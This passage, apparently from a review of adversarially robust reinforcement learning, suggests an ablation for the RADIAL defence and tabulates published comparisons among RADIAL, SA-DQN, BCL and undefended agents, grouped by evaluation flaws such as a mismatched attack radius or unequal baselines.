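A useful addition would be an undefended agent trained without an attacker on a wider variety of starting states. If that agent did as well as the new defence, the benefit would come from the variety of experience. An agent trained with RADIAL's loss on the same range of starting states would separate the effect of the loss from that of the states.

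### The comparisons sorted by error

Some papers appear more than once below because their tables contain both matched and mismatched tests. "Unequal baselines" means the compared agents had trained for different radii.

| Error | Comparison | Effect on the ranking | What a matched reading supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger radius | RADIAL and SA-DQN on Atari at 3/255 and 5/255 | None in the original tests; stronger attacks at 5/255 reversed it on BankHeist | Both withstand ten-step PGD at 1/255 |
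| Larger radius | RADIAL and undefended PPO on FruitBot at 10/255 and 20/255 | Reversed | RADIAL helps slightly at 1/255 |
| Larger radius | RADIAL and SA regularisation on Walker2d and Hopper at 0.15 | None | RADIAL leads under MAD at 0.075 |
| Different kind of perturbation | SA-DQN and ordinary agents under natural image changes | Reversed for several changes | SA-DQN's claim at 1/255 stands, with a possible cost elsewhere |
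| Different kind of perturbation | RADIAL under altered starting states | No matched ranking exists | Protection of observations need not transfer |
| Unequal baselines | BCL trained for 25/255 and RADIAL for 1/255 | A probable tie on Pong at 1/255; reversed on BankHeist for BCL's best version at 15/255 | RADIAL also withstands larger radii when trained for them |
| None | RADIAL and SA-DQN on Atari at 1/255 | – | RADIAL has the higher clean return on two games |
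| None | RADIAL and SA regularisation on HalfCheetah up to 0.15 | – | The order at 0.15 is uncertain |
| None in radius, but unequal computation | BCL and single-phase training for 25/255 on Pong | – | Raising the radius gradually helps greatly |
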